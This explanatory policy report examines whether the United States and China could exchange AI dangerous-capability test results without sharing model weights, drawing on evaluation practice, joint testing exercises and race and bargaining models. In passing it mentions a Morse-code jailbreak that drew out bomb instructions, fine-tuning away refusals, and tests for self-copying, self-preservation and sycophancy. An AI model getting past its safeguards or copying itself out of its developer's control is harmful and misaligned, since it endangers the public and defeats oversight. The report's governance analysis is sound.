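# Exchanging AI capability test results between the United States and China without sharing model weights

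## What is being proposed, and why results are separate from models

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI models, and each government has reason to worry about what the other's models can do. One proposal for easing that worry is that each country would tell the other how its most advanced models performed on tests of dangerous abilities, such as mounting cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon, but keep the models themselves secret.

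On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" through the Super Intelligence Dialogue, their new government talks on AI (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a shared position that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither the AsiaOne report nor the Xinhua report mentions exchanging test results.

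Governments that exchange testing practices explain to each other how they test a model. Exchanging results discloses much more, because it also includes what the tests found in particular models.

### Model weights and access to them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. An automatic process repeatedly adjusts the weights while the program works through huge amounts of text and other data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should release their models, describes the weights as capturing what a model has learned. Two models can run the same code, but one may write working software and the other gibberish because their weights differ.

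A country that shares a model's weights therefore gives away the capability too. The weights are a file, which costs almost nothing to copy compared with training the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped produce. The recipient still needs powerful computers to run the model, but can skip the research that went into making it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, warns that a rival who stole the weights could erase what may be years of technological advantage.

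The recipient can also alter the model. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, and a small amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove them while leaving the model's abilities intact. The original owner also cannot take the weights back. Bengio and colleagues point out that when anyone can download a model's weights, as with open-weight models, the developer cannot recall the copies or make their holders install a correction.

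Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have become particularly important publishers of open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer withhold them. The proposal therefore matters most for closed models and for any model in the months before its release.

Some arrangements fall between keeping a model completely secret and letting anyone download it. The most familiar is query access, which lets someone send inputs to a model and see its outputs while the developer keeps the weights. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot has a form of query access. The developer can record what users ask and can cut off their access.

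### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they use substitutes. A simple cyber example with invented figures shows the steps.

The testers begin by choosing a threat, such as a person with little training using the model to break into a company's network and copy its files. To compare results, two countries would have to care about the same threats, and some evidence suggests that the United States and China do. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. But they collected the documents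 in April 2024, and American policy has changed a good deal since.

Next the testers write tasks that simulate the threat. In computer security, a common form is the capture-the-flag exercise. The testers set up fifty practice computers, each with a deliberate flaw in its defences, and hide a short string of text, the "flag", on each one where only someone who had broken in could read it. A model that returns the right string has broken in. The score is less informative the more the practice computers differ from a real company's network, which has staff watching it and defences that change.

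The third step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. If testers type a question into a chat window, the model may describe an attack but be unable to carry it out, because it can't run commands. So they connect it to a command line and standard security software, and let it keep notes and try again after a failure. They may also fine-tune it so that it no longer refuses. Small changes can matter a great deal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the discovery that telling a language model to "think step by step" significantly improved its performance on many tasks.

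Then the testers score the attempts. The model might capture 6 of 50 flags through the chat window and 31 with the full set of tools. The weights and practice computers are the same in both runs, and only the elicitation differs. Counting flags is easy, but other threats need more elaborate scoring. For some of them, testers run an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it with, say, only an internet connection.

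Last, they compare the score with a threshold, a level set in advance that requires action. If the developer had decided that 25 flags would mean holding the model back until it had stronger safeguards, it could go ahead with the release at the first score but not at the second. Real decisions seldom follow automatically from a score. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

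The phrase "could not rule out" reflects a general limit of the method. The thirty-one captured flags are only a minimum, because a more skilled tester might get the same model to capture forty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for AI safety, concludes that no existing test can establish that a system lacks a particular dangerous ability. One of its examples is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after the system's release.

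### The proposal and its two hopes

A test result records how a model performed on specific tasks, with specific tools, on a specific date, such as capturing 31 flags out of 50. A government that received the result would learn something about the rival's model, but could not use the result to break into a computer or to run, copy or alter the model. The proposal depends on this separation between results and models.

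Results are not completely separate from models, because a score means little on its own. If Washington told Beijing only "31 out of 50," Chinese officials would not know whether the fifty computers had flaws that a student could find in an afternoon or flaws that would take a professional team a month. They also would not know how hard the testers had tried to elicit the model's abilities. The full proposal is therefore that each country keeps its model weights but gives the other the results of dangerous-capability evaluations of its frontier models, with enough detail about the tasks and elicitation to make the results interpretable.

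Published work has discussed similar exchanges. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers whether the British and American government institutes that test AI models should share evaluation results, among other things, with a network of similar institutes in partner countries. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends that the two rivals share methods, rather than results, of testing for dangerous capabilities.

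One benefit supporters can hope for from an exchange of results is that each side will stop overestimating or misreading the other. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that without any information on testing or safeguards, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side has abandoned safety in a reckless race. Bessent described a related purpose for the new dialogue, which he said should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times. Diplomats would call an exchange with this aim a confidence-building measure, a step, often voluntary, by which rivals share information or restrain themselves to lower the risk of misjudging each other. Thurnherr uses the same term for openness among the testing institutes.

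The other hope is to reduce race dynamics, the pressure on each rival to cut safety work for fear that the other will get ahead. A company that believes its competitor is a month behind may feel unable to spend two months on testing. If it learned that the competitor was a year behind, it would have time for those tests. Sheehan expects that knowing more about the other side's safety practices can reduce some of this pressure.

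One of the two hopes can come true without the other. Suppose American officials believe that Chinese models are far behind in cyberattack, and an honest Chinese result shows them to be nearly level. The result would correct the misreading but probably increase the pressure to hurry. Sheehan also wants each side to know about the other's safety practices, and a capability score is direct evidence only of capability. It is indirect evidence of practices, since a country that can report a serious test must have carried one out.

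### The two standing objections

Critics of an exchange can object that nobody could trust the results. A government might understate what its models can do to avoid alarming a rival into a faster programme, or overstate it to deter one. Sheehan accepts that American officials could not just take the word of Chinese counterparts who said they were testing for a given risk, but he says that conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. That answer works better for methods than for results. A competent reader can judge a description of a test on its merits, whoever wrote it, but a score is a claim about a model that the reader is not allowed to examine. Scores therefore need verification, which means checking a rival's statement without relying on trust in the rival.

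The second objection is capability leakage, meaning that exchanging results could give a rival knowledge that makes its own models stronger or its attacks easier. Elicitation is the most obvious route, since a technique that improves a model's performance in a test will often improve it in use too. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good quantitative test of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Even the scores may be useful to a competitor. Thurnherr warns that leaked evaluation results could point others to lines of research they would not have thought promising, and for this and similar reasons advises the British and American institutes against sharing results from unreleased models with their partners in the network by default. An exchange between Washington and Beijing that covered unreleased models would give such results to a rival.

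Specialists have not given up on cooperation over testing despite these two objections. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Bucknall and colleagues judge that it is harder for rivals to cooperate on evaluations than on verification methods or common safety protocols, but say this is no reason not to try.

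The two objections are hard to meet together because addressing one tends to make the other worse. In the example above, revealing "31 out of 50" does little harm, but the figure is impossible to check. A complete record of the 31 successful break-ins would be far more convincing, but it would also serve as detailed instructions for breaking into computers.

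## What could be exchanged, from test methods to access

A government that wanted to tell a rival about its tests could choose among at least eight kinds of disclosure. Short of sending the weights, these range from least to most revealing, starting with a list of the risks it tests for and ending with query access to the model.

One invented example can illustrate all eight. American testers give an unreleased model 40 tasks in breaking into computers, and it completes 14, or 35%. The United States has set a danger threshold of 40%, and developers must hold back any model that reaches it until stronger safeguards are in place. Chinese officials are the recipients in this example, but an exchange would run both ways, and American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese model.

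### Testing practices

If Washington sent only its list of tested risks, Chinese officials would learn what American testers look for, such as hacking ability, but not how any model performed. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to report dangerous abilities within the United States, gives an example of such a list. It includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattack, social engineering such as deception and persuasion, and autonomy, which covers long-term planning and self-copying. Chinese officials would have to trust that the tests take place. They would also have to assume that both countries mean the same thing by a phrase like "advanced cyberattack", which is doubtful, since many of the experts interviewed for the paper independently complained that current definitions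 are too vague.

Even a list of tests can reveal something about a developer's models. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese, points out that when a developer starts testing for a particular dangerous ability, outsiders may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models could have that ability.

The next step would be to share test procedures. The United States might explain that it uses 40 capture-the-flag tasks, gives the model a command line and standard security software, and allows ten attempts at each task. Chinese specialists could then judge whether the test was serious and copy it for their own models. They would not know the model's score, and they would have to trust that the testers had followed the procedure with that model.

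Washington could also disclose its danger threshold and what happens when a model crosses it. This would show Chinese officials what American officials consider dangerous. If the rule were to withhold models scoring above 40%, Chinese officials could predict that a model scoring 50% would stay unreleased, but only if they trusted the U.S. government to enforce the rule against a company eager to release it. They would also need the test procedures to interpret the threshold, because 40% on student exercises is a much lower bar than 40% on professional ones.

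Risk lists, procedures and thresholds fit within the "best practices" for testing that Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange. The remaining disclosures go further because they concern test results, test questions or the model itself.

### Results

The smallest disclosure of a result is a yes-or-no answer about whether the model reached the threshold. Here the answer is no, since reaching 40% would have taken 16 completed tasks. Chinese officials would learn that the model fell short, but not whether it had completed 15 tasks or none. They would have to trust the score without seeing it, and they would not know how sure the testers were.

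In this case the testers shouldn't be very sure, because the 40 tasks are a sample of the similar break-ins they could have set. With a different 40, the model might have completed 11 or 18. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the model's true success rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 14 out of 40, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives about 22% to 50%.

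The 40% threshold is inside that range, so the model's true rate could be above or below it. A model with a true rate of 45% would still complete fewer than 16 tasks in about one test out of five. If the model still succeeded 35% of the time, the testers would need about 370 tasks to bring the top of the range below 40%.

A more cautious government could answer "no" only when the whole range was below the threshold. Under that rule, the model would get a "no" only if it completed nine tasks or fewer, so a score of 14 would be too high. Two countries that exchanged yes-or-no answers without first agreeing on the rule could therefore give opposite answers for the same score.

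Sending the score with its error range avoids this problem. Chinese officials would see 35%, with a range of 22% to 50%, and could apply their own rule. They could also follow changes over time. If the next American model completed 30 of the same 40 tasks, its range would be about 60% to 86%, a clear improvement.

However, the range accounts only for chance in which tasks the testers chose. It doesn't account for weak elicitation or faulty tasks, so the receivers must trust that the testers tried hard and that the test worked. A team that forgot to give the model a command line could report a very low score with a narrow range.

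Sharing task-by-task results and transcripts, which record each step the model took, would help with both worries. Chinese specialists could see which 14 tasks the model completed, whether it failed the others because they were too hard or because they were broken, and whether the testers gave it the right tools. They would still have to trust that the records were complete and came from that model.

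Broken tasks are common enough to affect scores. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes tested two open-weight models on hacking tasks. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The models could still have completed the affected tasks in other ways, but Seah and colleagues warn that the faults may have caused the tests to underestimate success rates. In the invented example, if five of the 26 failures came from tasks that no model could have completed, the corrected score would be 14 out of 35, or 40%.

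### Test questions and query access

Washington could also send the 40 tasks. Chinese testers would still have to take the American score on trust, but they could find out how hard the tasks are by running them on their own models and on models that anyone can download. The American result would look unremarkable if a downloadable model completed 13 tasks, but alarming if no other model completed more than two.

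The sender would also have to trust the receiver not to train models on the test questions. A model that has seen the questions during training may score higher than it would on new ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government testing institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private. Once both countries had the questions, neither could be confident that the other's later scores on them reflected its models' capabilities.

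With query access, Chinese testers would no longer depend on the American score. They could send the model their own tasks, use their own elicitation methods and look for dangers the Americans had not considered. But they would have to trust that the model they were querying was the one the Americans had tested, and that the developer had not restricted it. They also could not fine-tune it unless the developer offered that service, so if the model refused to attack a practice computer, they might not learn whether it could.

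### Comparing scores from two countries

Suppose Beijing replies that its model completed 20 out of 40 tasks, or 50%. The two scores don't support the conclusion that China is ahead unless the tasks, elicitation and scoring match.

A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The institutes in the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe used two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). In one set of runs, the same model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. No other factor that the institutes studied had as large an effect. A Chinese model that scored 50% on easy tasks could therefore be much less capable than an American model that scored 35% on hard ones.

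Elicitation is less predictable. The institutes varied a setting called temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. One model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures they tried, while the other model's score changed much less. Doubling the amount of text the models could process in each attempt produced almost no extra successes, and changing the prompts had no significant effect overall. Testers have to experiment to find out which settings matter for a given model.

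The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises against using identical settings for different models when the aim is to learn the most that a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. For dangerous-capability evaluations, matching elicitation therefore means making an equally good effort with each model. Negotiators would find it harder to write this standard into an agreement than to write in a list of settings.

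For scoring, by contrast, the network's guide recommends using the same criteria and graders every time. Different scoring rules can produce very different results. On Intercode, one model completed 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. A country that counted a task as complete after a single success would report a much higher figure than one that averaged all ten attempts.

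Automatic grading can also make results differ. In a separate part of the exercise, which tested whether models would take part in fraud or leak private information, Seah and colleagues compared human graders with language models that graded the same work. The humans and the language models disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grading model and the language, and the language models were usually more lenient.

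Even if everything matched, scores of 14 and 20 out of 40 would not show which model was better. The range for the Chinese score is about 35% to 65%, which overlaps substantially with the American range. Two equally capable models would differ by six or more tasks about one time in five.

### Joint testing by government institutes

Some governments have already practised testing the same models together. In November 2024 ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. China is not a member. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

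The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. In the pilot, carried out in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers all ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They used public tests of mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages, recorded their settings and prompts, and compared how these affected the results. The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

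The third, which Seah and colleagues report, was the largest and came closest to testing dangerous capabilities. Nine members took part. The United States did not, but the testers used a version of Cybench made public by CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. The fraud and privacy tests covered nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese. When testers translated a name in a task but not in the matching software tool, the tool sometimes failed, which worsened the model's result. The United States and China would face the same problem if either translated the other's tests.

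These exercises show that institutes from different countries can agree on tasks, run them together and find out why their results differ. They are weaker evidence that governments would exchange sensitive results. The pilot and the hacking tests used models that anyone could download, so no country had to disclose a secret. Seah and colleagues also state that the models' capabilities were not the main focus. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who controls the design and running of such tests, found no published joint exercise after the third.

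### Cross-testing by rival companies

Two American companies have come closer to an exchange between rivals. On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Each company gave the other limited query access without sharing its weights.

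The tests mostly examined how the models tend to behave, rather than the most harm they could do. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* describes sharp differences in how the companies' models handled made-up facts and refusals. Both companies also found cases of sycophancy in which a model encouraged harmful behaviour.

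In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models under a legally binding contract. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the plan, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The contract would have let each company query the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones. Both companies promised not to keep the other's data.

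Ehsan (2026), relying on a summary of other reporting, writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal fell through for unknown reasons. He suggests that legal liability makes such deals unstable. If a company released a model after a rival had warned in writing that it was dangerous, the warning could become evidence in court. He infers this about cross-testing in general, and it is not a documented reason this deal failed.

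Fear of lawsuits would probably matter less to two governments than to OpenAI and Anthropic. But if either company had broken their contract, the other could have gone to an American court, whereas no court could make Washington or Beijing keep a promise about data or access.

### Proposals for what to share and what to withhold

Thurnherr proposes how the British and American institutes could decide what to tell the rest of the network. For each kind of useful information, they would ask whether it is sensitive or proprietary and whether a leak could advance the development of more capable models or threaten national security. Her provisional answers fall into three groups.

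| Default | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share | Lessons from running an institute; standards for evaluations and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research findings; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods, including tasks and elicitation; test results, once the model has been released |
| Withhold | Test results before the model's release; access to unreleased models; weights and other proprietary information; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

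Under this scheme, the institutes would withhold the result of 14 out of 40 until the model's release and then decide how much of it to share. That timing is awkward for a US-China exchange, because a warning about a dangerous model is most useful before the model is released. Thurnherr accepts that the institutes might share some of the withheld information with individual trusted allies, but China is not one of them.

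Guest and Williams, writing with China in mind, divide tests by the ability being measured. They consider it safer to discuss the technical details of tests for abilities that could help a model escape human control, such as copying itself to a server its developer doesn't run. A rival would struggle to turn such an ability into a weapon, whereas instructions for drawing out a model's hacking skill could help an attacker. By this reasoning, American testers could explain in detail how they test for self-copying, but not how they elicited the 14 break-ins. Guest and Williams acknowledge that the division is imperfect, because methods for measuring how well a model acts on its own could help anyone trying to build a more capable one.

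Canada's AI safety institute proposes a different limit in a paper that UK AISI summarises. The institute argues for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive details such as collections of hacking or weapons questions and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. Under that approach, the United States could describe how it ran the cyber test but would withhold the 40 tasks, so Chinese testers could not run them on their own models to learn how difficult they were.

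## How knowing a rival's capabilities changes a race

Exchanging test results could ease a race only if governments hurry less once they know more about each other's AI systems. Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models of races to study whether they would, and find that it depends on what the governments learn. Learning that one side is far ahead tends to calm a race, while learning that the two sides are close tends to make it more dangerous.

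The best-known of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They were surprised to find that the danger grows as the teams in a race learn more about capabilities, including their own. In some cases, however, disclosure makes the race in their model safer.

### A race between two teams

Two teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

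A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values the rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how bad it is to lose. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. How widely capabilities vary, m, also matters, because cutting corners seldom changes who wins when m is large.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither team could do better by changing only its own. They start with the case in which neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. They justify this assumption by arguing that AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

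Two teams in the same state of ignorance choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by 0.01:

- Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which equals es, so the expected gain is 0.01 × es/m.
- In the half of races that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by 0.01. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1/2.

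At equilibrium, the gain equals the loss, so es/m = 1/2. Both teams therefore choose s = m/(2e), capped at 1. With m = e = 1, both choose 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Suppose both teams know both capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − lead, so winning is worth at most s − lead to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake if s − lead ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e. The leader chooses s = lead/e, again capped at 1.

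With m = e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. The average gap between two numbers picked uniformly at random from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the winner's average safety is also 1/3. The average risk is therefore 2/3 when the teams know all the capabilities, up from 1/2 when they don't.

### Large leads and near-ties

The average is taken over races with very different risks. A team with a known lead of 0.7 chooses a safety level of 0.7, and the risk is 30%. A team with a known lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk is 90%. When m = e = 1, a known lead must exceed one half to make the race safer than it would be under complete ignorance, and only a quarter of random pairs are that far apart.

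The United States and China can each test their own models, so the case of complete ignorance doesn't fit them well. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they expect to be behind. Exchanging test results would move the two countries from this case to the one in which each knows both capabilities.

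The table applies the formulas to two invented races, with m = e = 1.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if neither knows anything | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 50% | 55% | 90% |
| Average over all pairs | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The average risk in the last row rises when teams learn their own capability, but does not change further when they also learn their rival's. For these values, an exchange would therefore leave the average risk unchanged, but it would lower the risk when the weaker side had less than half the leader's capability and raise it when the two were closer.

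With other values, revealing a rival's capability can lower or raise the average risk of disaster. If losing is only half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5, m = 1), the risk falls from 56% to 42%. If losing is as bad as a disaster but capabilities vary twice as widely (e = 1, m = 2), it rises from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the increase to near-ties. When teams know only their own capability, a race is very dangerous only if both happen to be weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. When teams know both capabilities, a near-tie is enough to make the race very dangerous, and near-ties remain more common.

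Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that developers may be able to build some controls only once the rest of a system is highly developed. In a near-tie, the leader could not pause to build them without losing the lead, perhaps to a less careful developer.

Knowing that a rival is far behind can weaken the motive to race. Albert Einstein, whose warnings helped persuade the American government to study an atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

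### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, but in practice a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. The probability that a state wins becomes 1/(1 + exp(−d × gap)), where the gap is its score minus its rival's and d is the decisiveness of the race. When d is 0, the race is a coin toss. As d grows, the outcome approaches the original rule, under which the higher score wins however small the lead.

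A state with an advantage of 0.1 would win about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, about 65% at 6 and about 88% at 20. Cutting corners therefore improves a state's chance of winning much more in a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

They also find that decisiveness determines whether disclosure helps. In a simulation with fierce hostility (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and capabilities of up to 1.44, public knowledge of both capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above 6, and safer when it was below. Disclosure can add danger by showing rivals that they are nearly equal, which tempts them to skimp on safety, but they gain little by doing so when decisiveness is low and the race depends mostly on luck. Disclosure also keeps weak states from gambling that their rival is weak too, and this benefit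 fades more slowly than the harm as luck becomes more important.

It is hard to tell how decisive a real race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident the participants are. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily to build one, and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. By analogy, exchanging test results would do more good early in an AI race than near its end, when each side could see what it would take to win.

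Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare the model with history. They use the space race as an example of a small gap made public. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and given its own a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its first satellite into orbit within four months. Their example of a small gap kept secret is South Africa, which had assembled a nuclear weapon by 1979 and built five more by 1990. This did not set off a race, because South Africa's rivals did not know how far it had got.

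These cases fit the model, but they are only illustrations, and each also had other causes. Many countries that could build nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute partly to the wide and well-known gap between them and the nuclear powers. But those countries also received help with civilian nuclear technology and had reason to fear retaliation if they built a bomb.

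A large gap doesn't always make the side that is behind more cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, the side that is behind holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the most bitter cases, in which a team would prefer a disaster to the other side's success.

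A country that learns it is ahead may not slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries choosing between a race and a moratorium, raises the possibility that certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence would encourage a confident frontrunner to race. If neither side could be sure of winning, both would have more reason to pause. So if exchanged test results showed the United States that it was well ahead, it might use the lead to take time for safety work, or it might conclude that it could win the race.

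### Why rivals hide or exaggerate their strength

These race models assume that the information each side receives is true. But governments choose what to reveal, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and they have reasons to mislead.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why sensible governments ever fight when both could avoid the losses by agreeing on the outcome in advance. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both would prefer any split that gave each at least $31. But if each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

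Rival states could solve the problem by sharing what they know about their strength. Fearon argues that they don't because each side also wants a good deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenge, or hide it because a rival that knew about it could prepare.

If a state could get better terms just by announcing that it was strong, weak states would make the same announcement, so their rivals would learn nothing from it. Fearon shows that when making an announcement has no downside for the state, it generally has no effect on the risk of war. To be informative, a signal must have a downside that a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to accept.

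Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had understood this, they might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria, as the Japanese had repeatedly offered to do. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan could not reveal its war plan without making it less likely to work.

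The same motives could distort AI test results. The race model suggests that a country slightly ahead would gain by seeming far ahead, because a large lead lets it win and still be safe, while a country slightly behind might prefer to look weaker than it was. Bluffing can also backfire, as it did when Soviet boasts about missiles in the late 1950s spurred the United States to build its own faster.

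Test results could lead to conflict even if both sides believed them. Fearon shows that two states may agree completely about their relative power and still go to war if one is rising quickly. The rising state cannot commit to being reasonable once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to a country on the verge of superintelligence, and describes the lack of a credible commitment as more dangerous than the lack of information.

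A rival could also use sabotage, which the race models leave out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a standoff in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They worry that this standoff would be unstable unless each country could see the other's projects clearly. Test results could help provide that visibility, but they could also show a government when to sabotage a rival's project.

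### News of position and news of shared danger

Besides showing where a rival stands in the race, a capability test can show how dangerous the technology is to everyone, including the country that builds it.

Test results can strengthen or weaken a country's incentive to hurry, depending on what they show. If Chinese officials learn that an American model is close to theirs, they have more reason to skimp on safety, because a small gain in speed could decide who wins. They have less reason to do so if they learn that models of this type tend to escape their operators' control, because the resulting disaster would hurt China whether or not it was ahead.

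Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his analysis of openness. He judges that openness about risks and safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps societies prepare but may make the race worse.

Recent economic models show how news of danger could change a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits grow as their technology advances, but whose progress may trigger a disaster that ends profits for both. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3%. If that month carries a 1% risk of disaster, the firm will continue whatever its rival does, but at a 5% risk it will want to stop, provided the rival stops too. The firms' interests then no longer conflict, but they still have to coordinate.

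Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for firms that can slow down and speed up again. When the hazard is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium but mutual restraint is not. When it is moderate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, only restraint is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in the model already know the hazard, but the results suggest that evidence could make mutual restraint possible between governments that had underestimated it. Both governments would need to be convinced, because neither would want to stop alone.

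*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability while a competitor decides whether to speed up its research. The proof shows the competitor that hurrying is riskier than it had thought. But it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced projects are more likely to turn up dangerous capabilities.

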